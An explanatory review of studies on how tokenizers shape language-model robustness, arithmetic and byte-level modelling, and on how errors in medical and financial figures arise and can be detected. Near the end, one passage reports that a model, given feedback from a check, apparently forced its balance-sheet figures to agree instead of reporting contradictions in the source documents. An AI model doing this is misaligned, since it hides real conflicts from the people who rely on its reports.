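To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Altıntaş and colleagues trained the 14 *TokSuite* models from scratch with the same architecture and text sources, and about one billion parameters each outside the vocabulary tables. Each model uses a different existing tokenizer and is named after it, so the "Gemma-2" model shares only its tokenizer with Google's Gemma 2. The vocabularies range from 259 entries for ByT5, which treats each byte as a token, to about 256,000 for Gemma-2 and XGLM.

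### The same starting values and the same number of tokens

A model's weights start as random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce noticeably different models after training. Altıntaş and colleagues could copy the same starting values into the layers of all 14 models, but each vocabulary needs its own table of embeddings. They therefore merged the vocabularies into one "super vocabulary", treating tokens with the same bytes as the same token. They gave each entry one random embedding, then copied into each model the embeddings for its own tokens. If two vocabularies both contain `doctor`, the token starts with the same embedding in both models, even if its ID differs.

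The models still aren't the same size, because a larger vocabulary needs a larger embedding table. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) report totals of 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*.

All the models trained on about 105 billion tokens. Because a Gemma-2 token covers several bytes, that came to about 471 GB of text for the Gemma-2 model and only about 100 GB for the ByT5 model. With equal text, the ByT5 model would have needed nearly five times as many training steps, and longer training usually improves a model whatever its tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues thought this difference in steps would distort the comparison more than the difference in text. Training on equal numbers of tokens is also the usual practice.

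### Accuracy on altered questions

The test starts from 40 easy English questions, such as the number of continents, which native speakers translated into Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. There are also 20 arithmetic questions and 44 on science. Altering all of these with typing errors, unusual formatting and other changes produced about 5,000 examples. The score is the relative drop in accuracy:

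drop = (accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered versions) / accuracy on originals

A model that falls from 90% to 72% has a drop of 0.20. The table shows half of the models, with the average for all 14 in the last row. "Noise" covers typing errors, missing spaces, scanning errors and lookalike letters.

| Tokenizer | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Numbers as English words | LaTeX | Scientific notation | Unicode styling | All changes |
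|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| ByT5 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| XGLM | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
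| Qwen-3 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Average of 14 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Unicode styling, such as letters in circles or in script, hurt performance the most. XGLM's tokenizer converts most styled characters to plain ones before it splits the text, and its drop was only 0.11. This is the clearest effect of a tokenizer in the study. But the conversion also turns a raised ² into an ordinary 2, and the model can't write the original character.

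Small changes in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, caused errors. All 14 models recognized m^3 as a unit of volume, but only eight did when it was between dollar signs (`$m^3$`), and only two when it also had curly brackets (`$m^{3}$`). Each change adds or alters tokens, but it also makes the expression rarer in ordinary text.

Keeping text in one piece didn't guarantee success. All the models identified CH4 as methane, but only those with the Llama-3.2 and GPT-2 tokenizers recognized a drawing of the molecule made of letters and lines. The model with GPT-4o's tokenizer failed even though that tokenizer kept the drawing's middle row, `H-C-H`, in one piece, while the GPT-2 model succeeded with the row broken up.

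A typing error can turn a familiar token into unfamiliar fragments. The Tekken tokenizer has `doctor` as one token but splits "doctro" into `doct` `ro`. For ByT5, only the order of two letters changes. Some errors have little to do with fragments, though. Six of the 14 models gave a wrong answer when a question about the number of days in a week had "weak" instead of "week", although both words are single tokens.

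### Small numbers of questions

The arithmetic results are too thin to compare number schemes. All 189 arithmetic examples are versions of about 20 questions, so one question is worth about five percentage points. When the questions were in Farsi, the Gemma-2 model had a drop of 0.53, which works out at nine fewer correct answers. In Italian, its drop was zero. (The published starting scores for arithmetic and science seem to have swapped labels, since those labelled as science are multiples of 1/21.)

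Altıntaş and colleagues also picked questions that more than 70% of the models could answer, which limits how much one tokenization scheme can outperform another. Writing numbers as English words lowered performance by an average of 0.36 both in the five models with single-digit tokens and in the three with three-digit groups.

Chance also affects the overall ranking. Two more copies of the Llama-3.2 model, with different random starting values, had average drops of 0.24 and 0.27, compared with 0.26 for the original. Every model except TokenMonster lies between 0.22 and 0.27, so most of the differences among those 13 are hardly larger than the differences among the three Llama-3.2 copies.

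The check with equal text points the same way. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on the same documents:

| Tokenizer | Tokens needed for the text | Drop with equal tokens | Drop with equal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 104.9 billion | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2 | 100.2 billion | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen-3 | 114.9 billion | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Comma | 169.8 billion | 0.22 | 0.24 |

They conclude that the amount of text doesn't explain robustness. That seems right for these four, although Comma's lead disappeared. The check also left out ByT5 and TokenMonster, whose models were trained on the least text.

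### Robust models with lower scores

Altıntaş and colleagues identify TokenMonster and ByT5 as the most robust. TokenMonster has only 32,000 tokens, learned entirely from English. It looks ahead before splitting text and limits how many ways it can encode the same word, for instance with or without a capital letter. The researchers suspect that this consistency explains its robustness. ByT5 handled spelling and grammar errors especially well, with a drop of 0.04 in English against an average of 0.11, but across all changes it ties with three other tokenizers.

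ByT5 and TokenMonster also started from lower scores than Llama-3.2, which the relative drop doesn't show. On the original English questions, Llama-3.2 got 100% right, ByT5 90% and TokenMonster 88%. Applying the relative drops for English noise to these scores gives about 85%, 77% and 79%. Llama-3.2 lost more than TokenMonster but still gave more correct answers.

Another test in the study shows that the measure can mislead. Altıntaş and colleagues ran the Gemma-2 model with a method that calculates probabilities byte by byte, much like ByteSampler. The model's drop shrank from 0.26 to 0.17, level with TokenMonster's. But its accuracy on the original questions fell from 86% to 65%, so it probably answered fewer of the altered ones correctly too.

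The paper also argues that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than a model's size or training. Llama-3.2 models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. However, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had a drop of 0.11, which is 0.15 smaller than that of the suite's Qwen-3 model, although both use the same tokenizer. That difference is larger than the range across all 14 tokenizers. Alibaba's model is larger and trained on far more data, so size and training can evidently make up for much of the weakness. Its drop on text with Unicode styling was still 0.30.

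Training on varied splits is another remedy. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models cope better with typing errors but remain sensitive to them. BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some merges so that the model sees the same word split in several ways, reduced the problem. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), small models trained from the start on random splits handled unusual splits better but predicted normally split text slightly worse.

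### Measuring general ability

The choice of tokenizer has a modest effect on standard benchmark scores. Lopardo and colleagues retested the 14 models and found that scores had a range of 4.5 percentage points, averaged over the five languages. Models with larger vocabularies tended to score better, but the link was statistically significant only in Italian. They also tested whether a long list of tokenizer measures, such as how many tokens a word takes, could predict the performance of 159 models. No measure did so reliably across languages, tasks and sets of models.

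Comparing how well models predict text seems simpler, but the usual measure favors some tokenizers. *Bits per byte* divides a model's total loss by the number of bytes in the text, and both *TokSuite* and Meister use it to compare models. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show the problem with untrained models that give every token the same probability:

bits per byte = tokens per byte × log<sub>2</sub>(vocabulary size)

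A vocabulary of 256 one-byte tokens gives 1 × 8 = 8, and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens that average four bytes gives ¼ × 16 = 4. The second model looks twice as good, though neither has learned anything. For English web text, the measure is most favorable to vocabularies of about 24,000 tokens.

Schaeffer and Koyejo found only weak correlations, from +0.02 to −0.30, between the bits per byte of Meister's trained models and their scores on four benchmarks. The scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs. Meister's link between broken-up names in code and worse text prediction should therefore be treated with extra caution.

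### Number schemes in models trained from scratch

The experiments that do compare ways of tokenizing numbers mostly favor single digits over three-digit groups. Dutulescu and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Yang and colleagues (2024) in which models using single-digit tokens were consistently better at arithmetic. Results from Kreitner and colleagues' small models, and from models trained only on three-digit addition, also favor single digits.

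Tokens can be too long. In *Convergent Evolution*, some models learned to add six-digit numbers using three-digit tokens, and others using one token for nearly every number. Only the models with three-digit tokens developed embeddings from which a probe could read the last digit.

Meister's models differ in how their tokenizers group digits. One measure, *digit boundary F<sub>1</sub>*, scores how closely a tokenizer's splits match groups of three counted from the right. Another records whether the tokenizer always splits numbers of the same length the same way. Meister reports that measures of digit handling correlate with task accuracy. This fits the experiments with commas, but a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits is also consistent, so the correlation doesn't show which scheme is best.

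Across these results, regular splits help and short output tokens are easier to learn. But the models were small, and single-digit tokens give a model more forward passes per number. Nobody has shown that the advantage holds in a large model with equal computation.

### Models that read bytes

In a byte-level model, every digit and every English letter is a separate token. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte-level and ordinary models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters. On CUTE, a test that includes spelling words and inserting or swapping letters, the smallest byte-level model scored 99.2% and the largest ordinary model 80.8%. The byte-level models were also better at reading text in images. On one benchmark, the largest byte-level model scored 42.4% and the largest ordinary model 34.7%.

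Byte models need more computation to process the same text, because a typical token covers about four bytes. They predicted text better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but worse than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. When Wang and colleagues ran the text through an ordinary model's layers four times, most of the byte models' advantage in text prediction disappeared. The benefit for general text therefore seems to come mainly from the extra computation, while the benefit for spelling comes from seeing the letters. The byte models also had help that the ordinary ones lacked, including extra embeddings for short sequences of bytes.

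Other designs save computation by grouping the bytes. A few layers read single bytes, most layers work on chunks of several bytes, and the last layers turn the chunks back into bytes. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) distinguishes fixed-length chunks, chunks set by an outside rule or program, and chunks whose boundaries the model learns during training.

Chunking makes models somewhat worse at working with letters. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, trained 24-layer models that split text into chunks at spaces, roughly one word each. They then trained all the models on the CUTE tasks. In the three chunking models below, 18 of the 24 layers process these chunks. Speed and memory are relative to the pure byte model.

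| Model | CUTE score | Training speed | Generation speed | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes in every layer | 76.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Byte and word layers interleaved | 68.1 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 0.47 |
| Word layers in the middle | 59.0 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 0.47 |
| Word layers near the start | 54.9 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary tokens | 39.7 | 3.21 | 3.62 | 0.52 |

The fourth design most resembles two chunking models, Meta's Byte Latent Transformer and Bolmo. Edman and Fraser found that, in smaller versions, attention between individual bytes mattered far more for these tasks than feed-forward networks that process individual bytes.

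A model doesn't learn to use bytes just by having access to them. *Bolmo* (2025) converts an existing model, Olmo 3, to bytes and raises its CUTE score from 56.9 to 78.6. Most of that gain came from the additional training, which included exercises on letters, because Olmo 3 reached 72.9 after the same training with its ordinary tokens. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a chunking model spelled 97.3% of words correctly, against 91.5% for a model with ordinary tokens. But it inserted a letter in the right place only 7.8% of the time, against 9.6% for the ordinary model, which was also better at all the tasks that involved rearranging whole words.

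Results on noisy text are mixed as well. On the *TokSuite* questions, the Byte Latent Transformer had a drop of 0.06 for English noise. The smaller Bolmo model had a drop of 0.23, a larger drop than any of the 14 models had. Both differ from the suite in training and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of chunking.

Even a pure byte model seems to form chunks of its own. Wang and colleagues had one copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words and returned to the same position while the model wrote several letters. They then averaged the hidden states over stretches of about four bytes in seven of the 28 layers. The model's scores stayed close to normal without retraining, whereas the same change badly damaged a model with ordinary tokens. A separate small model chose the stretches,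 so they may not match the byte model's own chunks exactly. But a separate hidden state for every byte was evidently no longer necessary by those layers.

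## Medical and financial figures: size of the risk and ways to detect it

In medicine and finance, a single wrong digit can change a dose or a company's reported profit. Language models make many mistakes with such figures, but recent studies mostly attribute them to wrong formulas or inputs, and less often to arithmetic. None of these studies changed the tokens while keeping the figures the same, so they can't show how many of the errors tokenization causes.

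### Errors in clinical calculations

The main test in this area, MedCalc-Bench, covers 55 clinical calculators, which estimate measures such as kidney function or cardiovascular risk. The model reads a patient's notes, chooses a formula, finds the values it needs and calculates the result. For most formulas, an answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the correct value.

In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade each step separately and allowed much smaller rounding differences than the original method did. GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, so the original method had accepted many answers with a faulty step or an imprecise result.

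They also counted the errors that Llama 3.1 8B made when it reasoned in writing, when it wrote Python code for the calculation, when they supplied the formulas, and when it had both kinds of help:

| Type of error | Written reasoning | Code | Formulas | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Missing value | 308 | 430 | 142 | 131 |
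| Clinical misjudgment | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 |
| Misread value | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
| Adjustment for age, sex or race | 148 | 93 | 44 | 43 |
| Rounding | 11 | 17 | 35 | 22 |

When the model used only written reasoning, about 17% of its errors were in arithmetic, counting every error in an answer that had several. Using code removed most of the arithmetic errors, but it didn't help the model choose the right formula, and the model misread more values than it did without code. The counts are approximate, because the grader agreed with medical experts about arithmetic errors only 74% of the time.

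*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) also found that recalling formulas was the biggest obstacle. When the prompt included the formula, the score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that recalling formulas accounts for about 30 percentage points of the test's difficulty, arithmetic for 5 to 13, and reading values from the notes for 3 to 5. The arithmetic figure is rough because it comes from comparing mid-range models with GPT-5.2, which may also be better at reading notes.

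The test covers doses only through a few conversions, such as converting a dose of another opioid to the equivalent amount of morphine. Krohn-Grimberghe found that the test's software multiplied fentanyl patch doses by 0.13 instead of 2.4, which made the result 18 times too low. A wrong formula can therefore cause a far larger error than a wrong digit in the middle of a number.

### Errors in financial figures

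*FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could look up data on the web and calculate financial indicators, such as a company's ratio of debts to assets. The best system got only about 40% of the final answers right. In 87.7% of the 300 failed attempts the researchers examined, the model's first error was collecting the wrong data, for example from the wrong row or year. Only 2.7% began with an arithmetic error.

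Arithmetic errors were probably rare because the models could run Python. Recording only the first error also hides any arithmetic mistakes that came after a wrong input.

Other studies found larger shares. *FinMMDocR* (2025) covers questions about financial documents, *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) covers credit card agreements, and *FinAuditing* (2025) includes a task in which models check figures in company filings against accounting rules. The table compares their results with those of the two studies already described:

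| Task | Arithmetic errors | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| Financial indicators | 2.7% | Wrong or missing data |
| Financial documents | 5% | Misread document |
| Credit card agreements | 14% | Wrong formula or rule |
| Clinical calculators | 17% | Wrong formula |
| Checking company filings | 70–83% | Arithmetic |

The range shows that the share of arithmetic errors depends heavily on the task, although the categories aren't identical. The arithmetic errors with credit cards include miscounting the days between two dates, and those in the last row may include some misapplied accounting rules.

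Accounting tests also suggest that models have trouble adding things up. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and other documents, and asked for both the bookkeeping entries and the final balance sheet. Their software calculated a second balance sheet from each model's entries. DeepSeek Chat's balance sheet was correct in 6.7% of cases, while the one calculated from its entries was correct in 47.3%. Four of the six models had gaps of 26 to 41 percentage points, and GPT-5 had none.

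These models often recorded the right amounts but reported the wrong totals. They may have added incorrectly, skipped an entry or put one in the wrong part of the balance sheet, so this difference alone is weak evidence about the effect of tokenization.

Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, looked at copying. Ten small open models had to find figures in American company filings and quote the passages they came from. Software accepted an answer only if the quote appeared word for word on the page and contained the figure. Even so, 944 wrong values passed:

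- 57% had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit, such as thousands instead of millions.
- 30% came from another column or period on the right line.
- 13% were figures for the wrong item.

A value with a changed digit would normally fail this check, because it wouldn't appear in a genuine quote. These percentages therefore leave out the copying errors that tokenization is most likely to cause.

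In the newest accounting tests, basic figures are rarely the main problem. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) reports that models got 100% of asset quantities and 97.8% of base amounts right in the best of three attempts, but often chose the wrong account or left out a line. In *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), the top model, Claude Fable 5, averaged 56.4% on the grading criteria, and no model completed more than 2.6% of tasks correctly in all eight attempts.

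### A wrong figure that looks right

Errors in digits may be uncommon, but they are hard to notice. In an example from *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a model gave a company's revenue as $2,949 million, but the figure in the annual report was $2,977 million. The characters "2,94" didn't occur in the relevant part of the report, so the model hadn't just copied a figure from the wrong line. With three-digit tokens, the two figures differ in one token, `949` instead of `977`. The example doesn't show which tokenizer the model used or why it made the mistake.

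A wrong digit is usually harder to spot than a misspelled word because any string of digits is a possible number. The wrong revenue figure is only 0.9% too low, so it looks plausible and would fall within MedCalc-Bench's 5% tolerance.

How much damage a wrong digit does depends on its position:

error = difference between the digits × place value

When numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5 made most of its errors in the fourth digit. In 11,831,536, that digit is a 3 and stands for 30,000. If the model writes 9 instead, the total is 60,000 (about 0.5%) too high but still has the right length and the right first three digits. The relative error can be much larger in a short number. For example, a dose of 175 mg instead of 125 mg is 40% too high.

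### Inspecting the tokenizer

The cheapest way to look for such risks doesn't require running a model. Meister's TokEval software, from August 2026, calculates measures such as digit boundary F<sub>1</sub>, the score for how well splits match groups of three counted from the right. The score combines *precision*, the share of the tokenizer's boundaries that are in the right place, with *recall*, the share of the right boundaries that the tokenizer includes:

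F<sub>1</sub> = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In 8302080, the right boundaries come after the first and fourth digits, which gives these scores:

| Tokens | Precision | Recall | F<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| `8` `302` `080` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `8` `3` `0` `2` `0` `8` `0` | 2/6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| `830` `208` `0` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result depends on the number's length. With nine digits, grouping from the left or the right gives the same boundaries, so both score 1.

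TokEval's measure of consistency, *digit split variability*, is 0 if numbers of the same length always split the same way. GPT-4's left-to-right grouping scores a perfect 0 for seven-digit numbers, even though it caused errors in addition.

These measures can identify numbers at risk, but they don't show how often a model will get them wrong. Meister's main results don't compare the measures with arithmetic accuracy. Higher digit boundary F<sub>1</sub> predicted lower scores on an English grammar test, which Meister attributes mainly to differences between tokenizer algorithms.

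Meister also used TokEval's measures to forecast how well a model with Llama 3's tokenizer would predict text. The forecast ranked the tokenizer first out of 40, but it came 21st. Meister therefore recommends the measures for ruling out unsuitable tokenizers, but not for choosing between similar ones. Outsiders can't run the full set of measures for models with undisclosed tokenizers, such as Claude.

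### Running the same sums in two formats

A more direct test is to give a model the same problems in two formats. Suppose an auditor takes 200 sums and asks a model for each answer twice, once with commas in the numbers and once without. In this invented example, the results are:

| | Right with commas | Wrong with commas |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without commas** | 160 | 6 |
| **Wrong without commas** | 24 | 10 |

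The model gets 92% right with commas and 83% without. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor needs only the 30 sums that the model got right in one format and wrong in the other. If commas made no difference, these should split about evenly between the two formats. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 324 / 30 = 10.8

By chance, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, and one of 10.8 or more about 0.1% of the time. (An exact version of the test, which Nandula used to compare models, gives 0.14% here and is better for small numbers.)

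The test assumes that the sums are independent, but they may not be if many come from the same template. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) used 1,100 cases from MedCalc-Bench, 20 for each calculator. Cases with the same calculator tended to succeed or fail together, so for comparisons of arithmetic, the 1,100 cases gave only as much information as about 120 to 190 independent ones.

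A significant result also shows only that the format matters. To test whether digit grouping is the reason, the auditor could add a third version with commas in unhelpful places, as Singh and Strouse did.

Comparing the model's answers in two formats can also reveal possible errors when nobody knows the right answers. In the example, the model made 34 errors when the numbers had no commas. For 24 of them, the answer with commas was right, so the mismatch would alert a person to check. The comparison would catch the other 10 only if the model gave two different wrong answers. It would also raise 6 false alarms, where only the answer without commas was right. If the model uses the wrong formula both times, the answers will probably agree and the error will go unnoticed.

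### Looking for errors at token boundaries

If digit grouping causes errors, they should cluster at certain positions within tokens. An auditor can check this by comparing the position of the first wrong digit in each answer with the token boundaries. An eight-digit answer such as `118` `315` `36` has three digits that begin a token. If errors were equally likely at every digit, about 38% would fall on these three. Almost all of GPT-3.5's errors in the most difficult sums were at the start of the second token, far more than chance would produce.

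Some digit positions may also be harder for reasons other than tokenization. To rule this out, the auditor can add commas to the numbers, which shifts the token boundaries, and check whether the errors shift too.

This method needs known answers and a fair number of errors. It misses tokenization errors that leave no clear pattern. It can also misclassify ordinary carry errors as grouping errors, because the last digit of a token is prone to carry errors even when commas are well placed.

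### Reading signs of error from hidden states

Hidden states can reveal some errors before the model writes its answer. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, asked Gemma 2 2B to add pairs of three-digit numbers and examined the hidden state at the equals sign. They trained one probe to predict the first digit the model would write and another to predict the correct first digit. They flagged an answer as wrong when the two predictions differed. Most versions of this detector were over 90% accurate in the later layers.

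A probe might do the addition itself instead of reading the model's result. Sun and colleagues tested this by training probes on the fifth layer, where the probes could already read the digits of both addends with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes were doing the addition, they should also have been able to predict the sum from that layer. They predicted it reliably only from much later layers, so they probably relied on the model's own partial calculation.

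The same detectors were over 80% accurate on the steps of written solutions to word problems. When Sun and colleagues asked the model to redo the steps that a detector flagged, it corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without introducing errors into any correct ones.

These figures come from test sets in which about half of the answers were wrong. Errors are rarer in practice, so many of the answers a detector flags will be correct. Suppose a model gets 100 of 10,000 sums wrong, and a detector classifies 90% of both the right and the wrong answers correctly. It flags 90 of the wrong answers but also 990 correct ones, so only one in twelve flagged answers is wrong.

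The experiment also covered only the first digit of short sums in small models, so it doesn't show that a detector could find a wrong digit in the middle of a long number. Such a detector would need the model's hidden states, which users of commercial models normally can't access.

### Whether the model's confidence gives warning

Many systems can report the probability the model gave each token. A low probability can show that a digit is difficult, but not necessarily that it is wrong. GPT-3.5 was equally uncertain about the fourth digit whether it got that digit right or wrong, so a warning based on probability would have flagged correct and incorrect answers alike.

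Asking the model to check its own work has a different weakness. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether short solutions to word problems were valid. Some solutions contained a mismatch, such as a calculation that gave 13 followed by the conclusion that Jane has 16 apples.

To detect errors, the models relied mainly on attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the numbers in the text with each other. They did most of the addition in later layers. If a solution contains 5 + 8 = 16 and concludes that Jane has 16 apples, the two results match, so the comparison can miss the error. When the researchers added information from later layers to earlier ones, the models became much better at detecting errors.

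The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and the additions were very simple. Larger models that reason in writing can recalculate the answer step by step and may do better. But a model that repeats the calculation with the same tokens could repeat the same mistake.

### Calculating with code

Ordinary software can recalculate a sum exactly, no matter how the tokenizer splits the numbers. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues tested how much this helps with clinical calculations. In two tests, they gave Qwen2.5 models the patient's notes, the formula and the correct values. The models calculated the answer themselves in one test and wrote a Python program to calculate it in the other. In a third test, the models wrote a program from the notes alone.

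| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate with formula and values supplied | 72.0% | 83.5% |
| Write a program with formula and values supplied | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Write a program from the notes alone | 28.0% | 44.7% |

For the smaller model, the gain from code could be due to chance. Of two other small models, one did better with code and the other did worse. The remaining errors included unnecessary unit conversions and picking the wrong row of a scoring table. Without the formula and values, accuracy dropped by more than 45 percentage points in both models, far more than code had raised it.

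A program can also run correctly but do the wrong calculation. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviews 100 errors by a system that wrote programs to answer financial questions. In 9% of them, the system had retrieved the wrong facts, and in 7%, the question or the answer key was faulty. The rest were logical errors, such as calculating a negative difference when the question asked only for its size.

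For standard calculations, calling a program that people have already tested is safer. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues wrote such programs for 22 of the 55 calculators, and these gave the right answer in every case when given the correct values. When the larger model wrote programs for the other 33, the combined system reached 91.1% accuracy.

Written reasoning can also reduce errors. In Nandula's test, all five ranked models with a reasoning mode gave fewer wrong answers that passed the check when they used that mode, but they generated 8 to 67 times as many tokens. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 74.6%, mainly because it often reached the token limit before giving an answer.

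Feedback from software can also cause new errors. When Tumpati and colleagues told three models where their balance sheets disagreed with their own entries, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But Claude Haiku 4.5 became 52 points worse at identifying contradictions between the source documents, apparently because the feedback led it to make the figures agree instead of reporting the conflict. Nandula found a similar problem when models could retry after a failed check. Phi-4 retried 177 answers, and 16 of them became wrong answers that passed the check.

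### Getting the right figures into the calculator

Tokenization can still cause a model to enter the wrong numbers into a calculator, which then gives the wrong result. In *IGC*, Dietz and Klakow (2025) built a calculator directly into Llama 3.1 8B, which then got 98% to 99% of answers right on a test with numbers of up to five digits. The model's three-digit tokens made it harder to tell which place each digit belonged to, which caused significant problems when Dietz and Klakow lined up the digits from the right, as people do on paper. Lining them up from the left, as the tokenizer does, solved these problems.

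A model that writes code has to copy the figures as text, which may mean regrouping the digits. Figures in financial statements usually have commas, but Python doesn't allow commas inside a number. If the tokenizer groups digits from left to right, the model has to turn `8` `,` `302` `,` `080` into `830` `208` `0`. Python accepts underscores, as in `8_302_080`, which would keep the original groups. The program could also receive the figure as text and remove the commas. None of these studies tested whether either method reduces copying errors.

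Software can check a copied figure by searching for it in the source, as Nandula's did. This catches most changed digits but not a figure from the wrong column or with the wrong unit. Nandula suggests also requiring models to quote the column heading and unit, so that software can check whether they belong to the figure. When the data is already in a spreadsheet or database, the model can instead name the row and column, and software can fetch the number. The model then doesn't have to copy the digits, but it can still choose the wrong cell.
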